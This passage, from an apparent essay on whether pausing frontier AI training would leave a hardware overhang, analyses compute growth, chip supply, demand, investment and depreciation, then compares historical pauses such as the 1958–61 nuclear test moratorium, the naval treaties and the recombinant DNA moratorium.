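| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.3-fold |
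| All AI chips sold since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.2-fold |
| New compute installed in 2025 | 2.7-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 4-fold |
| Google's TPUs, 2023 to 2024 | 3.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.65-fold | 4.5-fold |

The supercomputer figures come from Epoch AI, which found that performance doubled every nine months and cost doubled every 13 months. The spending figure in the middle rows is capital expenditure growth at the largest cloud companies, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Those rows are less reliable because the figure includes buildings and power equipment and leaves out smaller buyers. The same essay puts the historical improvement in chips at about 30 percent a year, which would give a 2.2-fold improvement in three years.

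Progress also comes in steps, with each new generation of chips. Based on Epoch AI's price estimates, Nvidia's A100 (launched in 2020) cost about $38,000 per H100-equivalent and the H100 (2022) cost about $25,000, a 1.5-fold improvement in about two years. A short pause could therefore include the release of a new generation or fall between releases.

Logan's figure is off by less for running models than for training them. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when the stock of compute grew 2.6-fold. Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) accounts for memory and how fast chips exchange data, which limit many agent tasks more than calculation speed does. If each unit of compute kept becoming 1.8 times as useful for agents every year, on top of the 1.4-fold annual growth in compute per dollar, a dollar would buy about 15 times as much agent capacity after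 three years. But Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow, so 15-fold is probably too high.

This faster growth matters for the overhang because reinforcement learning consists largely of running models, so hardware that makes agents cheaper to run also makes this training cheaper.

Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to chip design. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026 because demand was high. If a halt reduced demand, compute prices could drop very quickly, though only once. If 60 percent of a chip's price is profit and weak demand forced the seller to give all of it up, the same money would buy 2.5 times as many chips, about the same gain as three years of normal improvement.

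### Chips that arrive after orders stop

A company that stops ordering on the first day of a pause will still receive the chips it has already ordered. Epoch AI estimates the following lead times, or delays between planning an expansion and using it.

| Way to get more compute | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Rent chips | Almost none |
| Buy chips | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
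| Build a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A six-month pause would therefore end before most data center cancellations affected supply. During a two-year pause, much of the new supply would come from projects that companies had started beforehand.

Companies also own many chips they have not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Installing the rest would have raised the world's working compute by 25 to 67 percent without any new orders.

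In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026), a prominent critic of the AI boom, puts the value of chips bought but not installed at more than $200 billion and construction in progress at $374 billion. Zitron treats this backlog as a reason to doubt the boom. During a pause, it would allow computing capacity to keep growing if the owners could still afford to finish the buildings and connect them to power.

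Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. By comparison, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Power grids are delaying many of the planned projects, so a pause might give electricity companies time to catch up. Chips that would otherwise have waited for power could then be connected by the time training resumed.

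Committed data center projects may not add computing capacity on schedule, because companies order the chips, which make up much of the cost, after construction starts. A company worried about a pause might finish the building and power lines, then wait for news about the pause before installing chips. With such a site ready, the next expansion would take perhaps six months instead of a year or two.

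Lead times would also slow the recovery if companies did stop ordering. Suppose they cancel all new projects when a two-year pause begins. Deliveries continue for a year or more, then stop at about the time training resumes. Labs would have more chips than before the pause, but new data centers would take at least another year to build, so compute would jump once and then grow more slowly. Builders can sometimes work much faster, though. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

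### Customers for existing models

Chipmakers would have less reason to cut production if people running existing models wanted the chips that labs no longer used for training. The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Other companies used the rest for uses such as recommending videos, running open models, biology and robotics.

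Suppose the five developers used half of all AI compute, and half of that went to research that a pause would stop. The pause would free a quarter of the world's supply. All other uses would have to grow by a third to absorb it, which would take about five months if they doubled each year.

Recent demand has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process and generate, grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. The evidence for demand is indirect, and includes Google's token totals and usage at companies such as Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Models are also coming to need less computing per token, so ten times the tokens does not require ten times the chips. Even so, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI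 chips* (2026), updated in November, says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

This demand might weaken during a long pause, because much of it arose when models could suddenly do more. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as customers took up models for coding and agent work. A company that sells the same model for two years cannot repeat the growth that comes with a much better product, but it can still win customers who have not tried it. In mid-2025, for instance, only about 47 percent of software developers in one survey used AI every day.

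Customer demand would also make the restart more expensive. The overhang argument often treats chips that serve customers as a reserve that labs can move to training overnight, but if those customers pay well and have no other provider, a lab loses revenue on every chip it moves. A lab might accept that loss to get ahead of a rival, though it would probably move only some of its chips at first.

Labs could also expand by taking chips from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so with enough money they could have doubled their supply without anyone making a new chip. In 2026, Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Labs can expand this way without a pause, but a pause could postpone much of this expansion until development resumes.

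The two companies' growth also has a limit. If they start with a fifth of the world's compute, and theirs quadruples each year while the world total triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Gan's model assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months, which matches OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025 but would be too fast for a long pause. Training runs face the same limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, faster than chip sales are growing now. Labs that returned to trend after a long pause might therefore find that the trend had slowed.

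### Investors and the risk of a slump

A halt could also frighten investors and start a long slump. Total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Companies used to pay for much of this from their own profits. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep spending at that rate, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings.

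AI developers have made similar bets on growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. A lender who expected revenue from better models to cover this spending would have good reason to reconsider lending during a ban on training them.

Epoch AI's account of lead times suggests how investment might stop during a pause on frontier training. Investors usually pay for an expansion in stages because they do not know whether the next stage will be profitable. They fund a larger cluster, wait for the resulting products to earn money, and then decide whether to continue. During a pause, they would still see what existing models earned, but they would not learn whether the next tenfold increase in compute was worth buying.

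The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment provided almost 40 percent of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. If a pause suddenly reduced this spending, construction companies and equipment suppliers would also lose business, and banks might become less willing to lend to data centers even after the pause ended.

How much the compute stock grows during a pause depends heavily on which of these outcomes occurs. The estimates below start with a stock that has just grown 2.6-fold in a year and assume that no chips wear out. All rows except the first also include a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in compute per dollar.

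| Spending on chips during a two-year pause | Growth in the stock of compute |
|---|---|
| Sales of compute keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 6.4-fold |
| Spending stays at its earlier level | 3.1-fold |
| Spending falls by half | 2.0-fold |
| Spending continues for one year, then stops | 1.9-fold |
| Spending falls by 90 percent | 1.2-fold |

For the stock to quadruple, as in the round-number example, spending would have to grow by about 26 percent a year throughout the pause. That is much slower than its recent growth of 70 percent, but investors would still have to spend more each year while nobody was allowed to train a stronger model. If algorithms became nine times as efficient over the same period, the overhang would range from about 11-fold in the worst slump to 58-fold if sales kept growing.

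The table also shows why a slump would have to be severe to prevent a hardware overhang. Sales have grown so fast that one year of purchases at the pre-slump level adds almost as much compute as the existing stock. Even if companies halved their spending, they would double the stock in two years.

A slump could also make the remaining chips easier for new developers to get. Bankrupt companies would sell their chips or lose them to lenders, and rental prices would fall. Well-funded labs, or small groups that could not afford the chips before, might then buy a lot of compute cheaply. So a slump could leave fewer chips in total at the end of a pause while giving more developers enough of them to join a race.

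### How quickly old chips stop mattering

Chips wear out and become obsolete, which counteracts their accumulation during a halt. Obsolescence alone should reduce their value quickly. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, replacing an existing chip's compute costs 29 percent less after one year and about 74 percent less after four. A halt that slowed the development of new chips would also slow this loss.

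Actual chip prices depend as much on demand as on age. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Even if the second part was as large as the first, the rent would be $25,000 a year per H100-equivalent, about the price of a new H100. The rent also covers power and buildings, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. Still, chips about two years old were clearly worth a lot to a lab that urgently needed compute. The same chips could lose most of their rental value if a pause removed that urgency.

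Old chips also matter less because companies keep adding new ones. Epoch AI finds that a generation of Nvidia chips tends to fall below half of the total compute of all Nvidia chips about four years after its launch. The share would fall even if every old chip still worked, so it does not indicate how long chips last. During a pause with few new orders, old chips would keep a larger share of the total.

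The exact service life of chips makes little difference in a short pause, unless that life is very short. The next table shows how much of the starting stock would be retired during the pause under three assumed lifetimes, if the stock had grown 2.6-fold each year before it.

| Service life | Lost during a two-year pause | Lost during a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 38 percent | All of it |
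| 4 years | 15 percent | All of it |
| 6 years | 2 percent | 38 percent |

Most chips would be young when the pause began, so if chips lasted at least four years, at least 85 percent of them would still work after a two-year pause. In a five-year pause, the whole original stock would be gone before training resumed if chips lasted four years and nobody bought replacements. Records of failures and resale prices would help narrow these estimates, but owners can also run old chips for longer when new ones are scarce, or scrap working chips to free up electricity.

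### Researchers who leave, move or stay

Staff are harder to count than chips, and whether they keep their skills depends on what a pause allows. If a pause banned only large training runs, most researchers would probably have enough other work to stay, although they might forget how to handle failures that appear only in very large runs. A ban on all capability research would push more of them into safety work or out of the labs. Many could still use similar skills in robotics, biology or recommender systems, which already use large amounts of AI compute.

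A lab may be able to lose many researchers without slowing down much. *notfnofn's Shortform*, on LessWrong, asked how many researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI progress over the next year. One reply estimated that the number would have to fall about 15-fold, which would take Anthropic from around 1,000 researchers to 66 chosen at random. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, losing half the researchers would slow progress by about 16 percent, and losing 80 percent of them by about a third.

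That estimate is rough, and the person who made it thinks it could be too high. It also describes random staff losses at a lab that keeps working. During a halt, the people with the best offers elsewhere might leave first, and the few who know how to run the largest clusters could be much harder to replace than the average researcher.

High pay can bring researchers back quickly. When Meta decided in 2025 to catch up in frontier AI, it offered top researchers enormous pay packages. A rich lab could do the same shortly before a known restart date. After a slump, fewer labs could afford it, and researchers who had settled into other work might doubt that the new jobs would last.

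AI agents may reduce the need to rebuild teams. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If agents can do the work of people who left, a lab could replace much of its lost staff by running agents on chips it accumulated during the pause. Those chips would then be unavailable for training, and the agents would still need someone to decide which experiments to run. No frontier lab has gone through a long halt in training, so any estimate of how many experienced people a fast restart would require is a guess.

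## Civilian technologies and research fields that were held back

Wars, regulations and technical problems have stalled other technologies for years at a time. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, published in December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched for technologies that had stalled while their inputs kept improving and had then quickly caught up. He concluded that there were no such cases.

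### Heninger's search

Many technologies depend heavily on one input, as AI does on chips and vehicles do on engines. They improve when their design or that input improves. In Heninger's definition, an overhang can develop if something stops progress on the technology but not on the input. The cause has to come from outside, such as a war or a regulation, because a speedup after engineers solve a technical problem is little evidence of what would follow a government ban. He kept the other terms broad to avoid missing cases. Progress could mean lower costs, higher output or a better record, and even a country's general industrial capacity could count as an input.

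Heninger used two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a product's average cost and the quantity produced. The other collection is 21 case studies that AI Impacts compiled for a project on sudden jumps in technology. He looked through several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked what had caused the pause and the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

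Optical fiber best fits the pattern of a delay followed by a larger gain. Engineers improved the cables in generations, and most new generations needed one major change. The fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Record energies in particle accelerators also rose in waves, as physicists got all they could from one design and moved on to the next. Heninger ruled out both cases because technical problems caused the delays.

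The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry meanwhile became more efficient and other countries kept producing alcohol, so American producers might have restarted with much cheaper methods. Heninger could not find comparable cost data from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that costs fell suddenly, but drinking habits are a poor measure of technology.

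He concluded that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible but should not be the default expectation. He thought that if the ban ended at all, AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one.

### The land speed record

Heninger found only one case in which an outside event interrupted progress and growth was faster afterwards. It is the land speed record, the highest speed reached by a vehicle on land. Drivers raised it from 134 mph in 1922 to about 369 mph in August 1939, using ever larger piston engines. The Second World War then interrupted the attempts, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The last column below extends the straight line through the 1922 and 1939 records, which rises by 13.6 mph a year.

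| Date | Driver | Engine | Record (mph) | Prewar trend (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | John Cobb | Piston | 369 | 370 |
| September 1947 | John Cobb | Piston | 394 | 480 |
| August 1963 | Craig Breedlove | Jet | 407 | 690 |
| October 1964 | Art Arfons | Jet | 537 | 710 |
| November 1965 | Craig Breedlove | Jet | 601 | 730 |
| October 1983 | Richard Noble | Jet | 633 | 970 |

In 1963, Breedlove broke a 16-year-old land speed record in a car with a fighter jet engine. The half-brothers Walt and Art Arfons then built rival jet cars (Michigan Public, 2024). In two weeks of October 1964, the competitors pushed the record from 413 to 526 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts progress at 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car and 164 mph a year from then through 1965. The later rate was about 12 times the prewar rate.

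This looks much like the jump in the overhang argument. Another industry had improved jet engines, and once racing teams could use them, they made years of progress in weeks. But the record did not fully catch up with its old trend. It was about 300 mph below the trend before Breedlove's first jet run and still about 125 mph below it at the end of 1965. It then rose by only about 5 percent in 18 years, partly because the power needed to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of speed, so going 1.5 times as fast takes more than three times the power. More compute also brings diminishing returns in AI.

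The end of this pause is hard to date. Racing resumed soon after the war, but Cobb's 1947 car had the same type of engines as his 1939 car. Jet engines at first went only to military aircraft, and Heninger says they were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. For much of the pause, then, drivers were free to race but lacked the better engine. This resembles a rule that keeps the best chips away from AI labs while other industries go on improving them, more than it resembles a ban on training.

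The sport's rules may also have delayed the jump by discouraging earlier attempts with jets, a factor Heninger does not mention. The international motor racing federation required an engine to drive the car's wheels, which a jet engine does not do, and it initially refused to recognize Breedlove's 1963 record. According to AI Impacts, the car and motorcycle federations agreed only in December 1964 to accept any vehicle that ran on wheels. The record had already reached 537 mph by then, so the rule change itself did not cause the jump.

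Heninger gives less weight to this case because the stakes were low. Even the most expensive record cars cost no more than tens of millions of dollars. If the technology had been more important, he thinks, someone might have used a jet engine sooner and spread the gains over more years. That may be true when nobody forbids using the better input, but under an enforced ban developers can't use it early. A more valuable technology would also have more money and more competitors ready to resume development when the ban ended.

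### When the input is the limit

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself. If that research stops, better inputs improve the technology little, so no overhang develops. In AI, though, the main limit might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

Nuclear power fits the first description. American reactors became steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety regulation reversed the trend. Heninger points out that people who want looser rules hope for a tenfold fall in construction costs, to their 1960s level. If they believed in an overhang, they would extend the old trend to the present and expect reactors to become a million times cheaper. But much of the saving in a trend like this comes from experience building reactors, which progress in other industries can't fully replace. The trend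 is also weak evidence, because Heninger fitted it to only four years of data and doubts it would have lasted.

Jet cars fit the second description, because racing teams did not have to develop the engine and it made an enormous difference to their results. The one technology on Heninger's list that clearly depended on an outside input is also the one whose performance jumped. A single case can't prove the objection, but this one supports it more than it supports his conclusion.

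AI development has something in common with both car racing and reactor building. As Heninger notes, racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt in racing could not slow the engines' development, whereas a pause in AI could reduce demand for chips. Like reactor builders, AI labs learn by doing. The more they depend on that experience, the less they could do with new chips on the first day after a pause.

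### What a search without clear cases can show

Few of the several hundred graphs can test the overhang argument. A useful case needs a pause with an outside cause, an input that kept improving during the pause, and a restriction that later ended more or less completely. Heninger does not say how many cases met all three conditions. He reports that many series showed similar or slower growth after a pause, but does not say how many of those pauses had outside causes. Leaving aside the interwar navies, which commenters proposed later, only the land speed record and Prohibition come close to meeting these conditions among the cases he describes, and he has no cost data for Prohibition.

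Suppose a fixed share of suitable pauses leads to rapid catch-up. The table shows how large that share could be while leaving a 5 percent chance that a search would find no examples.

| Suitable pauses examined | Largest share that could lead to catch-up |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |

If Heninger had found no catch-up in 100 suitable pauses, an overhang after an AI pause would look unlikely. But if he examined only three, he could have missed catch-up even if it usually happens. He also found one partial example, which makes it even harder to establish from so few cases that catch-up is rare.

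His method could miss some jumps as well. He looked for growth that returned to the old trend, but progress can speed up sharply after a pause without reaching that trend, as in Gan's model. Yearly data can also hide a jump that takes only weeks.

If governments rarely ban a technology and then lift the ban completely, historians will find few overhangs, even if every full repeal would cause one. Heninger thinks most bans last, and he cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff on policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in state referendums. The chance that such a policy was still in effect fell to about 40 percent over a few decades and then leveled off. Heninger treats this as evidence that bans last, but it also means most of these policies eventually ended.

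### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Heninger's example of a ban that ended only in part is the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. The moratorium was much narrower than the ban on all such experiments that he describes. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. The moratorium was voluntary, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

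Some scientists already wanted to do the forbidden experiments. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that researchers had been requesting plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria, for the same kind of tumor virus work that the biochemist Paul Berg had given up two years earlier. Permitted research and commercial planning continued during the moratorium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974. Ideas, methods and demand could therefore accumulate, but the halt lasted only about seven months, and scientists had no growing stock of equipment comparable to AI chips.

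Work resumed in stages. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1975) recommended that most experiments go ahead under four levels of containment. The lowest required basic precautions, such as not eating in the laboratory, and the highest required air locks and showers. Scientists were to start with strict standards and adjust them as they learned more, but keep postponing the most dangerous experiments, including any that copied genes for toxins. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976 and began to relax them in late 1978.

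Progress after the restart was fast. Scientists working with the new company Genentech used bacteria to make a human hormone, somatostatin, by December 1977 and human insulin by September 1978. But the field had also moved fast before the moratorium. Researchers first joined DNA from unrelated species in 1971, and by October 1973 they had copied frog DNA in bacteria. That history is too short to show a trend for comparison, and Yi gives no count of experiments before and after the halt. Patents and venture capital also help explain the later pace. The record shows no clear jump in progress after the halt, although a small one could be hard to see.

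The restrictions did change what researchers worked on. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so Genentech avoided the rule by building an artificial gene. Competition also made people less careful. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the results after learning of the breach. An observer in one laboratory there found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Staged limits can spread out progress after a pause only if competing laboratories obey them.

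A pause by a single laboratory had a different effect, because its rivals could immediately use the knowledge it had already built up. In the winter of 1971, Berg's group decided not to put tumor virus DNA into bacteria. The next year, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, helped discover an easy way to join DNA but did not use it to clone genes. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who worked with bacterial DNA instead, had cloned genes by March 1973.

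### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that scientists can study the threat it might pose. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) describes two studies from 2011 that enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air. Forty virologists, alarmed by the risk, adopted a 60-day pause on such work. In 2014, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It ended the moratorium in 2017.

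The government withheld money but did not ban the research, so scientists could continue with other funding, in other countries or on other viruses. Methods for reading and building DNA could also improve, because many other fields use them. In 2016, for example, Canadian scientists reconstructed horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. US funding later resumed under a new federal policy for reviewing risky virus experiments.

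It is unclear whether the field then jumped. Pollack and Cobb mention no burst of experiments after 2017, but their essay is about which experiments scientists should refuse to do, and they did not count experiments. Grants and publications from before 2014 and after 2017 could show whether activity rebounded, but not whether scientists had caught up in what they could do, because the field has no single measure of its best performance.

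## Arms-control pauses that ended in rapid building or testing

Heninger searched civilian technologies and found one partial case of catch-up. Weapons programs offer better-known examples. The Soviet Union ended a three-year halt in nuclear testing with the most intensive series of tests any country had carried out. The American navy grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, after the treaties limiting warships lapsed. North Korea followed a halt in long-range missile tests with a record number of launches in 2022. People remember these pauses because of how they ended, so these examples can't show how often a pause ends in a rush. They are better evidence of what makes a rush possible, and whether it comes from means accumulated during the pause or from a new threat of war.

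### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. All three kept designing and making warheads, and no inspectors watched the test sites. France had not joined the pause, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960.

The commitment weakened well before anyone broke it. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of the bomb, the United States let its formal commitment end but promised to give public notice before any test. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged on January 3, 1960, not to test unless Western countries did. The halt rested on those two statements for the next 20 months. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* recounts that nuclear weapons establishments were pushing hard to resume testing during this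 time. On August 31, 1961, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb the next day.

The Soviets could start that quickly because they had prepared in secret. Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts and scientists thought the preparations must have taken at least a year. Some suspected that the Soviets had been setting off underground explosions all along.

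Soviet designers also had a backlog of weapons to test. The United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), approved six days after the first explosion, lists weapons for shooting down missiles, very large and very small bombs, and designs that would need less nuclear material or give more explosive power for their weight. The fuller text, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), adds that the Soviets might want to try out untested weapons already in their stockpile. But according to the estimate, tests of new designs were very unlikely to affect Soviet military strength within the next few months.

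The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. On October 30 it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as the largest earlier American one. Standard tallies give these yearly numbers:

| Year | Soviet tests | US tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 6 | 18 |
| 1956 | 9 | 18 |
| 1957 | 16 | 32 |
| 1958 | 34 | 77 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 |
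| 1962 | 79 | 96 |

The Soviet Union made up for the whole moratorium in 16 months of testing, but the United States did not catch up. The Soviet Union carried out 138 tests from 1959 to 1962, compared with the 136 it would have carried out at its 1958 rate. That year was unusually busy because both countries had hurried to test before the halt. At its average rate for 1955 to 1958, the Soviet Union would have carried out only 65. The United States carried out 106 tests from 1959 to 1962, compared with 308 at its 1958 rate and 145 at its average rate for 1955 to 1958.

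The United States was ready for a small test but not for a large series. It set off a small underground explosion in Nevada on September 15, two weeks after the Soviet restart, according to Realtime1960s, a site that retells the news of that decade. It resumed atmospheric testing on April 25, 1962, according to the site's *U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion*. Some of the almost eight-month delay was political, because officials argued at length over whether to test in the atmosphere at all. *Time* reported that few people in Washington doubted that the moratorium and the new Soviet tests had badly cut the American lead.

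In Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Khrushchev gives a different reason for the restart, saying that Western powers were threatening war over his proposed German peace treaty. The threat of war was real, since East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall less than three weeks before the first test. But if the preparations took a year, they began before that summer's crisis. The crisis may explain why Khrushchev chose September, while the series moved quickly because the designs, crews and equipment were already in place. This makes 1961 the best of the three cases for the overhang argument.

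### Warships after the naval treaties

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The treaty limited their construction of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers, but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. In the London treaty of 1930, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five countries also agreed not to start building replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, with some exceptions for France and Italy.

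The treaties limited the number of carriers, but much of what a navy needs continued to improve. Shipyards stayed in practice by building the permitted ships, and aircraft designers moved from biplanes to faster monoplanes with stronger engines. By 1941 a carrier could do far more damage than in 1922.

The Washington treaty's end date was known two years in advance. Japan gave the required notice in December 1934, so the treaty was due to expire at midnight on December 31, 1936. Earlier in 1936, Time reported, the British government asked Parliament for an extra $51.5 million for the navy, which would raise the naval budget by about 15 percent. Britain laid down two new battleships on January 1, 1937, the first day it could. Japan had cheated extensively while the treaty was in force, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history.

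Few people in Washington or London worried about the end of the limits. As the U.S. Naval Institute recounts, American and British leaders were sure they could outbuild Japan. According to the historian Stephen Pelz, the race that ended at Pearl Harbor began with the failed naval conference of 1936.

Readers of Heninger's study suggested the treaties as a case he had missed, and he looked up the total tonnage of many navies between 1865 and 2011. The data seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. In this data, the American navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. One commenter counted carriers instead, treating a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized fleet carrier, and found a more than eightfold increase during the war.

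The tonnage data are very poor, though. Naval Gazing persuaded Heninger not to trust them, because they mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves. Some figures seem to be off by a factor of 10, and Heninger could find no data for the period that were accurate even to within a factor of two. A twofold error could not explain an almost sixfold increase, but it could easily explain smaller differences between navies.

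The timing is also evidence against a simple release of stored-up capacity. In the four years after the treaty lapsed, the United States laid down only one fleet carrier. It began its huge carrier program after Germany defeated France in 1940, when Congress approved a 70 percent expansion of the navy. Naval Gazing's author told the commenter who counted carriers that without the war, the navy would not have had more than 30 fleet carriers by 1945, even if there had never been treaties. Heninger concluded that a rich country's naval tonnage depends mostly on the international situation, not on the technology.

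Battleships are a better example of catch-up, because navies started building them as soon as they could. The largest new warships grew from about 18,000 tons in 1906 to 42,000 in 1920. The Washington treaty then limited new battleships to 35,000 tons. At the old rate of growth, the largest ship of 1941 would have displaced about 78,000 tons. Japan's *Yamato*, completed that December, displaced about 64,000. Like the land speed record, the size of battleships jumped after the pause but did not return to its earlier trend.

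### North Korea's halt in long-range tests

In early 2018, North Korea stopped testing nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles ahead of a summit with President Donald Trump. The conflict research organization Crisis Group describes this halt as self-imposed. No agreement stopped North Korea from building missiles, and it still tested shorter-range ones. It launched no missiles in 2018 but more in 2019 than in 2017, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative data reported by the Greek newspaper Proto Thema.

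North Korea was also preparing a larger missile. It showed the Hwasong-17 at a parade in October 2020, 17 months before the March 2022 test that its leader, Kim Jong-un, reportedly ordered and guided. Before that test, North Korea made a thinly veiled threat to end the moratorium, and on January 30, 2022, it carried out its longest-range launch since November 2017. Not all of the new missiles worked. International Business Times lists a March 16 launch that failed when the missile exploded at an altitude of about 20 kilometers.

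North Korea's missile testing in 2022 far exceeded that of any earlier year. Dotto, Lendon and Yeung (2022), in *North Korea's record year of missile testing*, count four tests in 2020, eight in 2021 and more than 90 missiles in 2022, including 23 on a single day. The 2022 figure isn't exactly comparable with the others because it counts missiles, and one test can involve several. By mid-October 2022, North Korea had fired more than 40 missiles in just over 20 tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Ramps Up Missile Tests*.

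Most of this increase has little to do with the pause, which never covered short-range missiles. Snyder counts nine launches of intermediate or intercontinental range among about 90 in 2022 in *Missiles and Macroeconomy Mark North Korea's 2022 Troubles*. North Korea had successfully launched six such missiles in 2017. The 2022 pace was therefore faster than before the halt, but the average from 2018 to 2022 was fewer than two a year, so the later launches did not make up for those missed during the pause.

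The quality of the missiles is harder to judge. North Korea returned with a bigger missile than it had in 2017, and Statista's *North Korea* records a test of another new type, the Hwasong-18, in July 2023. Engineers had clearly made progress on the ground during the halt, but nobody knows how much sooner they would have finished these missiles if they had tested them in flight.

Both motives contributed to the launches in 2022. The Arms Control Association attributes the October tests partly to military exercises by the United States, South Korea and Japan. An expert told Dotto and colleagues that "test" was no longer the right word for most of the launches. Firing missiles in response to an exercise requires a stock of missiles, but the reason for firing them is political.

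North Korea has kept its halt on nuclear tests, the last of which was in September 2017, even though it broke its promise on missiles.

### The nuclear test moratoria since the 1990s

The major powers have kept to a similar pause for much longer. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998. By January 2026, the world had gone longer without a nuclear explosion than at any time since the first one in 1945 (Spaulding, *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, 2026).

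The restraint has lasted without a treaty in force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that 188 countries have signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, but nine countries that must ratify it before it takes effect have not done so. The treaty's monitoring stations are working, but inspectors can't yet demand short-notice visits to suspicious sites.

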